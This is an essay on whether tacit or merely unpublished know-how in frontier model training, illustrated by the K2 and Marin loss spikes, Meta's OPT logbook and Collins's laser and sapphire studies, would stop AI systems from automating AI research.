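# Tacit and merely unpublished knowledge in frontier AI training

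## Why know-how is said to stand in the way of automated AI research

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and their staff know a good deal about training that no paper contains. Some of this know-how (whatever lets people do a task well, whether or not they can state it) may be tacit, meaning that people act on it but cannot put it into words. Some of it is merely unpublished, and is recorded in a company's code, experiment logs and chat. The difference matters because the labs now want AI systems to do AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. One objection is that such a system would lack the know-how and could not acquire it by reading.

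### A run that kept failing at the same step

Training a language model means giving it text, having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that later predictions are slightly better. Engineers watch the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are and should gradually fall.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a training run in which restarting from a recent saved copy of the model did not reliably fix a jump in the loss. Near step 199,555 in the training of a model with 375 billion parameters, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from a copy saved at step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those six failed within the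 next few steps. The run got past this point only after going back to step 196,000, which meant repeating about 3,500 steps, or roughly 120 billion tokens of training. Around step 200,520 the problem returned. The run went back to the same saved copy more than forty times, and got past only after a return to step 200,000.

A monitoring program handles the routine restarts. Every half hour it checks the recent loss and rewinds the run if the loss stayed too high for ten steps in a row. The team set no limit on how often the program may rewind to the same point, because repeated failure there is the signal for an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back".

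A newcomer who had to make that decision with every published paper to hand would find several remedies. *COPUS* (2026), a paper mainly about batch sizes, lists the best-known ones in a paragraph. The engineers who trained Google's PaLM saw roughly 20 spikes, and each time they went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had set off the spike. The team behind another large model, OPT, lowered the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters, and restarted. More recent teams leave narrow spikes alone and roll back only for wide ones. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) regard the older measures as heuristics that treat symptoms. When they skipped the offending data in their own, much smaller models, this only delayed the next spike. They attribute one slow and fatal kind of failure to rounding error in the model's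 output layer, but they tested this on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the K2 spikes were mostly sudden and brief.

So the newcomer has several remedies but no rule for choosing among them. Rewinding a hundred steps, as in PaLM, would have taken the K2 run back to about step 199,440. The engineers went back to step 196,000, and their account gives no reason for choosing that step over 198,000 or 190,000.

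People sometimes miss the right remedy even when it is in the literature. Marin, a project that trains language models in public view, hit persistent spikes while training a model with 32 billion parameters. The team capped the size of each update more tightly, skipped suspicious steps, rebuilt the internal state of the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), and then switched to a different optimizer. None of these changes stopped the spikes for good. The team then added QK-Norm, a normalization inside the model's attention layers, and the spikes disappeared. Marin's engineers already knew that other groups had reported that QK-Norm helps, but they had left it out because an 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both trained smoothly without it. The team also heard conflicting opinions about the run. According to a report on the project's experiment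 tracker, some people said it was already doomed, while some trusted people said privately that it was probably fine.

The team therefore lacked a sense of how much weight a known fact deserved in its own case. Chan and colleagues make the general point that monitoring large runs involves heuristics and on-the-fly interventions, but the example they cite is Marin. Marin and K2 are both open projects, and nobody outside a frontier lab can say how often its engineers face such choices.

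### How a lab makes a model, and what it writes down on the way

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection with longer documents. Post-training then sharpens particular skills. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as searching the web or using a tool, a checking procedure scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Engineers may also train the model on worked demonstrations.

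Each such training job is called a run. During a run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the model at that moment. The K2 software saved one about every 250 steps. Resuming from the latest checkpoint is called a restart, and resuming from an earlier one is called a rollback. Pretraining the largest K2 model required 40 rollbacks.

A lab can rarely afford a full-size pretraining run, so it settles the main choices beforehand with small trial experiments. The K2 Team's choice of batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each step, is an example. The team began near a published figure, the 63 million tokens per step that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used for a model trained on a similar amount of text. It scaled that target down, tried it on three small models, and compared it with a batch half as large. Halving the batch lowered the final training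 loss by 2.7, 5.1 and 3.4 percent. On text held back from training, the loss fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 percent in two of the models and rose by 0.1 percent in the other. The team halved the batch for the real run on that evidence, though a more cautious team might have run a fourth trial first.

All this work leaves internal records. The most obvious is the code that prepares data and trains models, along with every earlier version of it, usually with a note on what changed. Configuration files hold each run's settings, such as its learning rate and mix of data. Experiment trackers are programs that plot the loss and other measurements during a run, and people often write up their findings beside the plots. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a tidy example of such records. For each experiment, it links to the discussion thread, the tracker report and a page for browsing the data, and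 many entries end with a one-line conclusion, such as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best" (a tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens).

Other records are less formal. Wikis are shared internal pages on how to do things. Incident reports describe what went wrong and what people did about it, and they can include information that the code doesn't. For example, Marin's engineers changed their code to keep a file of test questions out of the training data, but the questions got in anyway because their computers still held an older cached copy. Someone reading only the current code would conclude that the questions had never got in. Chat logs preserve questions, hunches and disagreements. Since engineers now do much of their work through AI agents, labs can also keep the transcripts, which show what a person asked for, what the agent tried and which results the person rejected.

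### Why absence from the literature proves little

Frontier labs publish less about training than they once did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024, with training data and training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about. The two averages are not directly comparable because, as Stanford University (2025) pointed out, the criteria changed between the editions and four companies were new. The 2023 average was 37, so 2024 may have been the unusual year. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

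The index covers much besides research, including energy use and usage policies, but there are also signs that labs are sharing less of their research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier labs "are disclosing less", and The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish openly because frontier companies were doing so less.

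Commercial motives explain much of the labs' silence about their training methods. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In 12 of the interviews, competitive advantage came up as a reason for labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. The same reasoning applies to the methods behind the models. According to a report relayed by the blog Roughly Daily, Chinese firms consistently publish more papers than American ones, and the leading American labs increasingly keep the details of their best models secret. If Chinese firms can put this kind of knowledge into words, American labs probably can too.

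The K2 Team notes that even open releases seldom disclose the pipelines that produce training data, and then documents its own in detail. Developers could evidently write this knowledge down, but most had not published it. The absence of know-how from the literature is therefore weak evidence that nobody can state it.

### The barrier argument

With these terms in place, the case against automation looks like this:

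1. Frontier training depends on know-how that is absent from public text.
2. AI systems learn mainly from the text and feedback available to them.
3. So they lack this know-how.
4. So they cannot automate frontier research until they acquire general, human-like learning on the job.

This argument is a composite, and the people who defend parts of it are mostly writing about something broader than AI training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues for the first three lines in the natural sciences, using the example of research on solid electrolytes, which are battery materials. Several groups may test a family of compounds and drop it without publishing a negative result, so a model trained on the published papers learns from the polished outcome but none of the reasoning. The paper argues that more of the same data would not restore what is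 missing. The sociologist Harry Collins and Simon Thorne go further. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), they say that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that forms in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently reach this knowledge.

The fourth line of argument comes mainly from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience while in use) a huge bottleneck. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel's claim is about general intelligence, and applying it to AI research also requires assuming that nobody can do a lab's research from documents. As of September 2025, UK AISI, the British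 government's AI Security Institute, also counted insufficient adaptability among the limits of AI systems.

Many people reject the argument, or proceed as if it were false. One frontier-lab scientist told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D", and 17 of the 25 interviewees described a similar path from coding to autonomous research. These were forecasts made in the late summer of 2025, and the academics among the interviewees were more sceptical of explosive growth. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that if a system is weak at some part of AI research, the company that owns it can watch it fail at the real task and build training to correct the fault, with help from its human experts. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports an argument by Budding (2025) that language models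 can acquire tacit knowledge, in a technical sense that concerns a system's internal structure. Transformer's article describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as more hopeful than Patel about continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that a breakthrough may be unnecessary, because a model with a long context (the amount of text it can take in at once), good summaries and detailed documentation could behave much as if it were learning on the job.

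### Where the argument breaks

Premise 1 is about public text, while premise 2 is about any text and feedback a system can get. A system that a lab runs on its own machines can get far more than the public can. If the know-how is in the lab's internal records, both premises can be true and line 3 still false.

The K2 run's tracker logs preserve the restarts, including the step each began from and how far it got. A system with those logs could see that short rewinds had failed at that point and a long one had worked, and it could compare the case with other rollbacks on the same model. The K2 Team has released its logs publicly. A frontier lab would keep the equivalent logs internal, but it could give its own systems access to them. The electrolyte example fails in the same way. The notebooks of the groups that abandoned the compounds might restore them, even though more published papers would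 not.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to reproduce published research, includes this possibility in its definitions. It calls a decision tacit if a reader cannot determine it from the paper alone but can recover it from the code of related papers, what happens when the program runs, or common practice across many implementations. That is a much weaker sense of the word than "cannot put into words". If know-how is tacit only in this weaker sense, a system with those resources has a way to get it, and line 3 does not follow.

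A defender of the argument can strengthen premise 1 to say that frontier training depends on know-how that is missing from labs' internal records too. The inference then looks much better, but the premise needs new evidence, since secrecy is no longer evidence for it. There is some evidence for the stronger premise. If the engineer who picked step 196,000 never wrote down why, the logs contain the choice and its result but not the reason. Forethought rejects the barrier but concedes that, while coding data is abundant, data that demonstrates research taste (the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve effort) is much scarcer, and that labs may have to record their researchers' screens to get it. The four lines don't establish how much know-how is missing from the records, or how much of that a system could work out from recorded decisions. Both are questions of fact.

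Outsiders, such as a start-up, a university group or an AI system working only from the public literature, cannot see a frontier lab's tracker or chat, so it makes little practical difference to them whether missing know-how cannot be put into words or is merely unpublished. They can hire people who have it, repeat the experiments at their own expense, or study open projects such as K2 and Marin. A test that gives an AI system only public papers puts it in the same position, and a poor result may be weak evidence of how the same system would perform inside the lab.

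## Kinds of knowledge that publications leave out

### What "more than we can tell" might mean

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He began one of his books from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know among a thousand others but usually can't say how. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that this leaves unclear in what sense Polanyi thought telling was impossible.

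Some knowledge may be unpublished only because nobody asked for it or because someone had a reason to keep quiet. Other knowledge may be possible to explain, but only with days of effort and words that nobody has coined yet. A third kind may be impossible to explain, however long a person tries. An AI system inside a lab could look up or ask for the first kind. Staff would have to spend time explaining the second, and the system would have to learn the third from something other than a description.

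Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* quotes Polanyi's broader claim that words, formulae, maps and graphs are "strictly meaningless" without a tacit contribution from the reader. A plot of the loss is useless to someone who has never learned to read one. But readers can learn this outside the lab that made the plot. An engineer from another company could follow most of the K2 logs.

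Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. Riders can't say how they stay upright, but Polanyi could give a formula for it. A rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. At a given angle, doubling the speed quadruples the radius. Nobody rides by working this out. Harry Collins, who has studied tacit knowledge in laboratories since the 1970s, remarked in 2010 that a robot with faster reactions might ride this way, and concluded that this part of riding is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human rider knows how to ride, and that Collins has changed the subject from the rider's knowledge to the task.

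The objection seems right about knowledge, but automation only requires that the task be done. An AI system can pick a rollback point by any method that works, not necessarily the one an engineer uses. An engineer's inability to explain a decision therefore doesn't show that the decision has no explanation, or that a machine couldn't use one.

### What it costs to write things down

Some economists think people use the word "tacit" far too freely. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) called their paper, *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, a sceptical economist's guide to the subject. According to Kimble, they divide knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what nobody can articulate. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second.

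Much of Cowan and colleagues' argument depends on the idea of a codebook, an agreed set of terms and rules that people use to interpret documents. They describe a team of researchers who know their codebook so well that they consult it only when they disagree or somebody's memory fails. A visitor would see skilled people working without a manual and might conclude that their knowledge was tacit. Cowan and colleagues think that many of the studies that made tacit knowledge famous contain this mistake.

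Other groups really have no codebook, often because everyone agrees about what they are doing and has no reason to write it down. For these economists, whether they should depends on whether the benefits justify the work of developing the concepts and vocabulary, writing the text, and keeping it up to date. Kimble notes that the upkeep is especially troublesome in a new activity whose terms are still changing. Model training is one such activity. A careful note on the best batch size for one model may be out of date by the next, and an engineer who sits beside the only three people who need the advice gains little by writing it up.

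The costs and benefits of codifying knowledge change over time. In *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, Cowan and Foray (1997) found that new technology was generally making codification cheaper. Steinmueller's *Economics of knowledge codification* similarly argues that the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge moves as technology changes. An engineer who works through an AI agent now produces a transcript without deciding to write anything. A lab that hopes to automate its research also has a new reason to pay for written explanations, because an AI system doing that research could use all of them.

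The economists' argument has a gap, however. A codebook needs a reader who can interpret it, and the critic Paul Duguid has pointed out that explaining codebooks with more codebooks is either circular or endless. Written records can also seem complete when they are not. Kimble cites the early efforts at Xerox, which recorded how the company thought its people should work but missed the practical knowledge that later proved vital. Cowan and colleagues set aside knowledge that can't be put into words, which leaves open how much of it there is. Better evidence comes from cases in which capable people tried to copy something from a written description and failed.

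### The laser that nobody built from a description

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures, the electric discharge that energises the gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the discharge across the laser's axis instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It had the device working in early 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it in 1970 as the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"). The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

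*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed people at five North American laboratories. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

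Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some of their scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing.

Even a willing teacher could leave out something important, because the builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One said he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

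The most famous detail is the length of the wire, or lead, connecting the capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Collins explained in *Physics Today*'s interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, which kept the lead short, but they often didn't know that its length mattered. Thornton doubts that this was knowledge at all, since they had copied a shape and nobody was paying attention to the length of the lead.

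The Canadian laboratory's notebooks probably wouldn't have been enough. Internal reports had failed, although a notebook can contain much more than a report, which is a tidied account. A sketch with measurements would have shown the short lead even if the person drawing it didn't think the length mattered. But one British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up. The source laboratory's notebooks might also only have repeated its mistaken belief about how precise the electrodes had to be. Comparing notebooks from several laboratories would have shown that a banister rail would do. A builder with several sets of notebooks and time to experiment might well have succeeded.

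Collins mentioned a later article that came closer to a full record, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. When an American university group set out to build a laser from it, they began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins didn't yet know whether they had succeeded. He also warned that his case was probably unusually favorable to his argument, because the field was so new that few of the builders had picked up its know-how during their training.

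A training run resembles the laser, but much of it is already text. Configuration files record settings whether or not anybody thinks they matter, so they often capture details like the laser's short lead. Marin's stale cached copy of its training data was an exception.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its ringing dies away after it is struck. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q. For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 none got much above 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure.

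*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally measured sapphire's Q, which is higher the more slowly its vibrations fade. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to track the vibration as it fades. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, and every leak shortens the ringing. Mistakes therefore tend to produce a low reading, and a group that gets one can't easily tell whether the crystal or its own technique is at fault.

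Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire he believed was excellent, and the group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece wasn't as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another piece. After 90 hours in the laboratory over one week, the group measured a Q above 10⁸.

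Collins divided tacit knowledge into five kinds to describe what the visitors had passed on. He used the term broadly, for anything scientists can pass on in person but have not put into words, formulae or diagrams, whether or not they could.

Concealed knowledge is knowledge that people prefer not to share or that a journal has no room for. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov took half as long and accepted a much poorer vacuum, because he could learn most of what he needed that way and save the best vacuum for the final run. A published paper would probably not mention the vacuum used in exploratory runs. Collins calls concealed knowledge "not very interesting" as a philosophical category, since only logistics or secrecy keeps people from sharing it. Cowan and colleagues, who cared about concealed knowledge,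 used the same words for knowledge that nobody can articulate. For frontier training, concealed knowledge matters most, since labs can show their own AI systems what they hide from outsiders.

Mismatched salience is unintentional. A difficult experiment has countless variables, and the expert doesn't realise the learner needs to hear about one of them, while the learner doesn't know to ask. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those planned for the real detectors. A book by the Moscow group included a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it as schematic.

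Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, when words, diagrams and photographs fail. A Glasgow experimenter worked with a crystal held by a thread, which needed a little grease where it touched the crystal. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. After one disappointing run, he looked at the band of grease and judged that there hadn't been quite enough, but he couldn't name an amount.

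Unrecognized knowledge passes from an expert to a learner without either of them knowing that it matters. The expert does something in a certain way, and the learner picks up the habit. Collins (2000), an earlier working-paper version of the sapphire study, gives the example of Stradivari's varnish, whose importance for the sound of his violins was discovered only centuries after his apprentices had learned to use it. Such knowledge can become ordinary written knowledge once somebody works out why the habit helps.

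The last kind is uncognized knowledge, such as the ability to speak grammatical sentences in one's native language without knowing how. Collins calls such an ability uncognizable if no one could ever understand it at the level of the brain. He thought no knowledge of this kind had passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the general language of science.

The Moscow notebooks would probably have helped the Glasgow group more than the Canadian ones would have helped the laser builders, because experimenters normally write down pressures, thread lengths and materials. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and even this, the oddest part of the technique, ended up on paper. When the Glasgow group found that only some people's skin worked, they noted a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease" in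 their notebook. The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience, since Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed a low reading. These attempts would appear in a notebook as a long series of failed runs, and Collins recommended that papers report how many runs a result had taken.

The right amount of grease and the right degree of polish on the tungsten wire, which the Russians used for their best measurements, are harder to get from a notebook. A notebook would list the Q of each run but not how the grease had looked, so a reader would have had to rediscover this by trial and error. That was possible, since an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently reproduced the Russian results with tungsten wire.

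A shortage of know-how also explains only part of the twenty-year delay; Collins says it caused "at least some" of it. Western scientists had wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, and some distrusted the results. The Glasgow group came to believe the results after a few days in Moscow, before anyone there had seen a high reading, and that belief kept them going through months of failure. Notebooks might not have persuaded them to try so hard.

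### Bodies and communities

*New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010) quotes Collins's later complaint that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, published the same year, presents a new classification with three kinds of tacit knowledge, based on what prevents people from making it explicit. People could describe relational tacit knowledge if they took the trouble, and it includes secrets and things that nobody happened to mention. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgments that change with the setting, and people acquire it by taking part in a community.

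According to Collins, only collective tacit knowledge is impossible to state in principle. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed Collins's book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), agreed. Patients can judge whether a doctor has been kind, but Henry thought nobody could derive a universal rule for doing so. He had run a study in which doctors and patients commented on recordings of their own consultations. Most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, meaning things they had merely failed to notice at the time. The method could only pick up what people were able to say, so it can't show how much they left out, but it suggests that people can put more into words when they have a record in front of them.

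Bodily skill matters little in model training. The main exception is the physical upkeep of the computers. Engineers otherwise work by typing code, settings and messages, all of which an AI system can also produce. An experienced engineer may recognise a dangerous loss curve at a glance without being able to say why, but the curve is a series of numbers that a program can also read. The laser and sapphire cases are therefore imperfect guides to AI research, because the details that would have been hardest to get from a notebook in those cases were matters of touch and sight.

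Collective tacit knowledge is more of a problem, because it may be needed for the judgments that Collins thinks language models can't make, such as which papers to take seriously. Turner (2013) disputes this category in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, which doesn't require any knowledge held by the group as a whole. If Turner is right, a newcomer to a lab learns many separate lessons, and at least some of them could have left traces in the lab's records.

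Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on secrets and other relational knowledge, which Collins regards as theoretically less interesting. Lynch studies them because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. For example, a method that a lab keeps in its wiki is explicit to the staff but may look like a mysterious skill to everyone else.

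### A division based on what an AI system could get

Neither of Collins's classifications quite fits the question of automation. He asks what two people can pass on when they meet, or what anyone could make explicit in principle. For a lab's own AI system, the question is whether it can find the knowledge in the lab's internal records and, if not, how else it could get it. That gives a different division, also with four parts.

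*Recorded knowledge* is stated somewhere in the internal records, such as a wiki page or a comment in the code. *Unwritten but sayable knowledge* is missing from the records, but someone could state it if asked. *Knowledge learnable from examples* is knowledge that nobody can state but that a system could learn from recorded decisions and their results. For example, Polanyi couldn't say how he recognized a face, but software learned to recognize faces from large numbers of labelled photographs. The *residue* is knowledge that isn't in the records, that nobody could state if asked, and that a system couldn't learn from the recorded examples.

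Collins's kinds fit into this division roughly as follows.

| Collins's kind | Where it mostly belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Recorded | The lab hides it from outsiders but usually has it on file |
| Mismatched salience | Recorded, or unwritten but sayable | The expert could explain it but sees no need |
| Ostensive | Learnable from examples | People can show good and bad cases but can't state a rule |
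| Unrecognized | Learnable from examples | Comparing results can reveal what nobody noticed |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | Learnable from examples, or residue | It depends how much of the skill shows in recorded work |
| Relational | Recorded, or unwritten but sayable | Someone could describe it with enough effort |
| Somatic | Mostly irrelevant | Model training makes few demands on the body |
| Collective | Residue, if Collins is right | People acquire it only by taking part |

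Several of these placements are doubtful. Mismatched salience counts as sayable only if somebody asks the right question, and the laser builders often didn't know what to ask. People can also answer confidently and be wrong. At most one of the scientist's four contradictory theories about his laser could have been right.

Unrecognized knowledge can be learned from records only if the relevant detail varies in them. If every laser in a laboratory had a short lead, no one could learn from its notebooks that a long one fails. The same applies to a setting that a lab used in every training run. An AI system could still rediscover the knowledge by changing the setting and running the experiment, as the Australian group did with sapphire. So even knowledge in the residue may only slow the system down and require it to spend resources on experiments.

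Collins's main example of uncognized knowledge was the ability to form acceptable sentences. Language models can now do this after training on text, though nobody gave them a complete set of rules, which suggests that at least some uncognized knowledge can be learned from examples. Research taste may not be learnable this way, because a lab has far fewer records of researchers choosing between two experiments than the trillions of words a model can train on.

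The decision to roll the K2 run back to step 196,000 could belong in any of the four parts. The reason may be in an unpublished chat log, or the engineer may remember it but never have written it down. If the decision was a hunch, a system might be able to learn the pattern behind it from the run's 40 rollbacks, or 40 may be too few examples.

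## What labs write down about training and what they do not

No frontier lab has opened its internal records, so outsiders can't count how many decisions like the K2 rollback have a written reason. A few teams have published some records, however. Meta released its engineers' logbook for a large model in 2022. Marin logs its experiments in public as it runs them, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, has published a long guide to what its engineers learned. All three wrote at least partly for outside readers, and teams that publish their records probably keep better ones than most. A frontier lab's internal records are likely to be untidier, but they also include a lot of chat that nobody would release.

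### Meta's logbook

Late in 2021 a core team of five engineers at Meta began training OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model they hoped would roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) covers the practical side of the run in about a page. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was also releasing all its development notes, including the day-to-day logbook. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the model, the logbook is 114 pages long and documents the work of the engineers on call.

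Hardware failures caused much of the trouble. They forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. The engineers estimated that the software had automatically restarted the run at least 70 more times.

Unlike the K2 Team, the engineers explained how they chose which checkpoint to restart from when the loss diverged. They had noticed that the multiplier that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero tended to fall sharply at the same time, and the numbers coming out of the model's final layer grew much larger. So they picked restart points where the multiplier was still at least 1 and after which the final layer's numbers would fall instead of growing without limit. This rule fits in one sentence, though the choices might have looked like instinct to an observer. The part about the multiplier is now out of date, because most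 teams use a number format that doesn't need one.

The paper gives much less detail about a failed experiment. It mentions that the team swapped its optimizer for a simpler one, SGD, found that progress soon stalled, and switched back. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, gave a fuller account in a talk at Stanford. The first attempt imitated SGD by changing the old optimizer's settings, but one of the changes never took effect, so the results were void. A later attempt used real SGD, but a bug disabled another setting the team wanted, and the learning rate was probably too low. Someone who read only the paper would conclude that SGD had failed at this scale, although the team had barely tested it.

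Some choices have no stated reason. The team dropped parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because they seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter trial model less stable, or because the team "otherwise deemed" them unsuitable. Whoever made that second judgment could presumably have explained it at the time.

Someone at the Stanford talk asked how the engineers could tell a bug from a bad setting or a hardware fault. Zhang answered that they had no good method besides trial and error, and that much of what they had learned about their chips would be useless on the next generation. Such knowledge is hard to write down and may not be worth the effort, since it becomes outdated so quickly.

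### Marin's open record

Marin keeps a public discussion thread for every experiment, including mistakes. Its software also logs each step's settings, code version, datasets, measurements and output files, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). On most days in the summer of 2025, one researcher kept the 32-billion-parameter run going while mostly working on other projects. That would have been much harder if the run's history had existed only in several people's memories.

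That run's configuration sets z-loss to 0.0001. A newcomer could copy the number without knowing its purpose, but the reason is documented. The loss of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model had started to rise near the end of training, when the learning rate was very low. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the tracker report on that problem, describes how the engineers added z-loss, a small penalty that discourages the model's raw outputs from growing too large. The loss did not rise in a quick test with the penalty, and a longer run confirmed the fix. Their plots showed that the gradient (which the optimizer uses to adjust each parameter) had exploded in the model's last layer well before the loss began to rise. Marin's retrospective on the larger run cites this experience as the reason for keeping the penalty on throughout the final phase.

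The retrospective also describes a failed experiment with the optimizer Muon. The team kept a learning-rate schedule designed for the old optimizer because retuning everything would have taken too long. After the run failed, the engineers wrote that they probably needed more time to tune Muon for this setting, so readers know not to rule it out on this evidence.

Other entries record things that a configuration file can't. Somebody accidentally switched off a safeguard that capped unusually large updates to the model. It was off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, and the engineers suspect that this made the run's worst instability more severe. The settings alone would show that the safeguard was off, but not that this was a mistake.

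Even a project that tries to log everything leaves gaps. Marin's list of experiments includes only those with at least one run or report, so an idea that someone considered and rejected doesn't appear there. Marin also invites contributors to coordinate on research directions on Discord, a chat service, so some of the discussion about what to try happens outside the experiment threads. One attempted remedy for the loss spikes came from a tip by an outside researcher, Luca Soldaini. The retrospective credits Soldaini and describes the remedy, but doesn't record whether the team asked for the tip or, if it did, why it asked Soldaini.

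### What Hugging Face put into print

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a guide based on training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. It begins with a complaint that research reports show only what worked, which makes every decision look obvious in hindsight. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, an abstract for a lecture on the same subject, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

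In the playbook's best-known story, a bug left SmolLM3 performing worse than the team expected after about a trillion tokens of training. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the software had split the model across several chips and started them all from the same random numbers, when each chip should have had its own. The fix was just to add each chip's number to the random seed, but the team had to restart the run from the beginning and discard the earlier training. A conventional paper would probably have described only the second run.

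The guide also contains counterintuitive advice. For example, scientific papers from arXiv can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent training data. This may be because they are specialised and written in a narrow style. Reading this in the guide could save a newcomer weeks of experiments.

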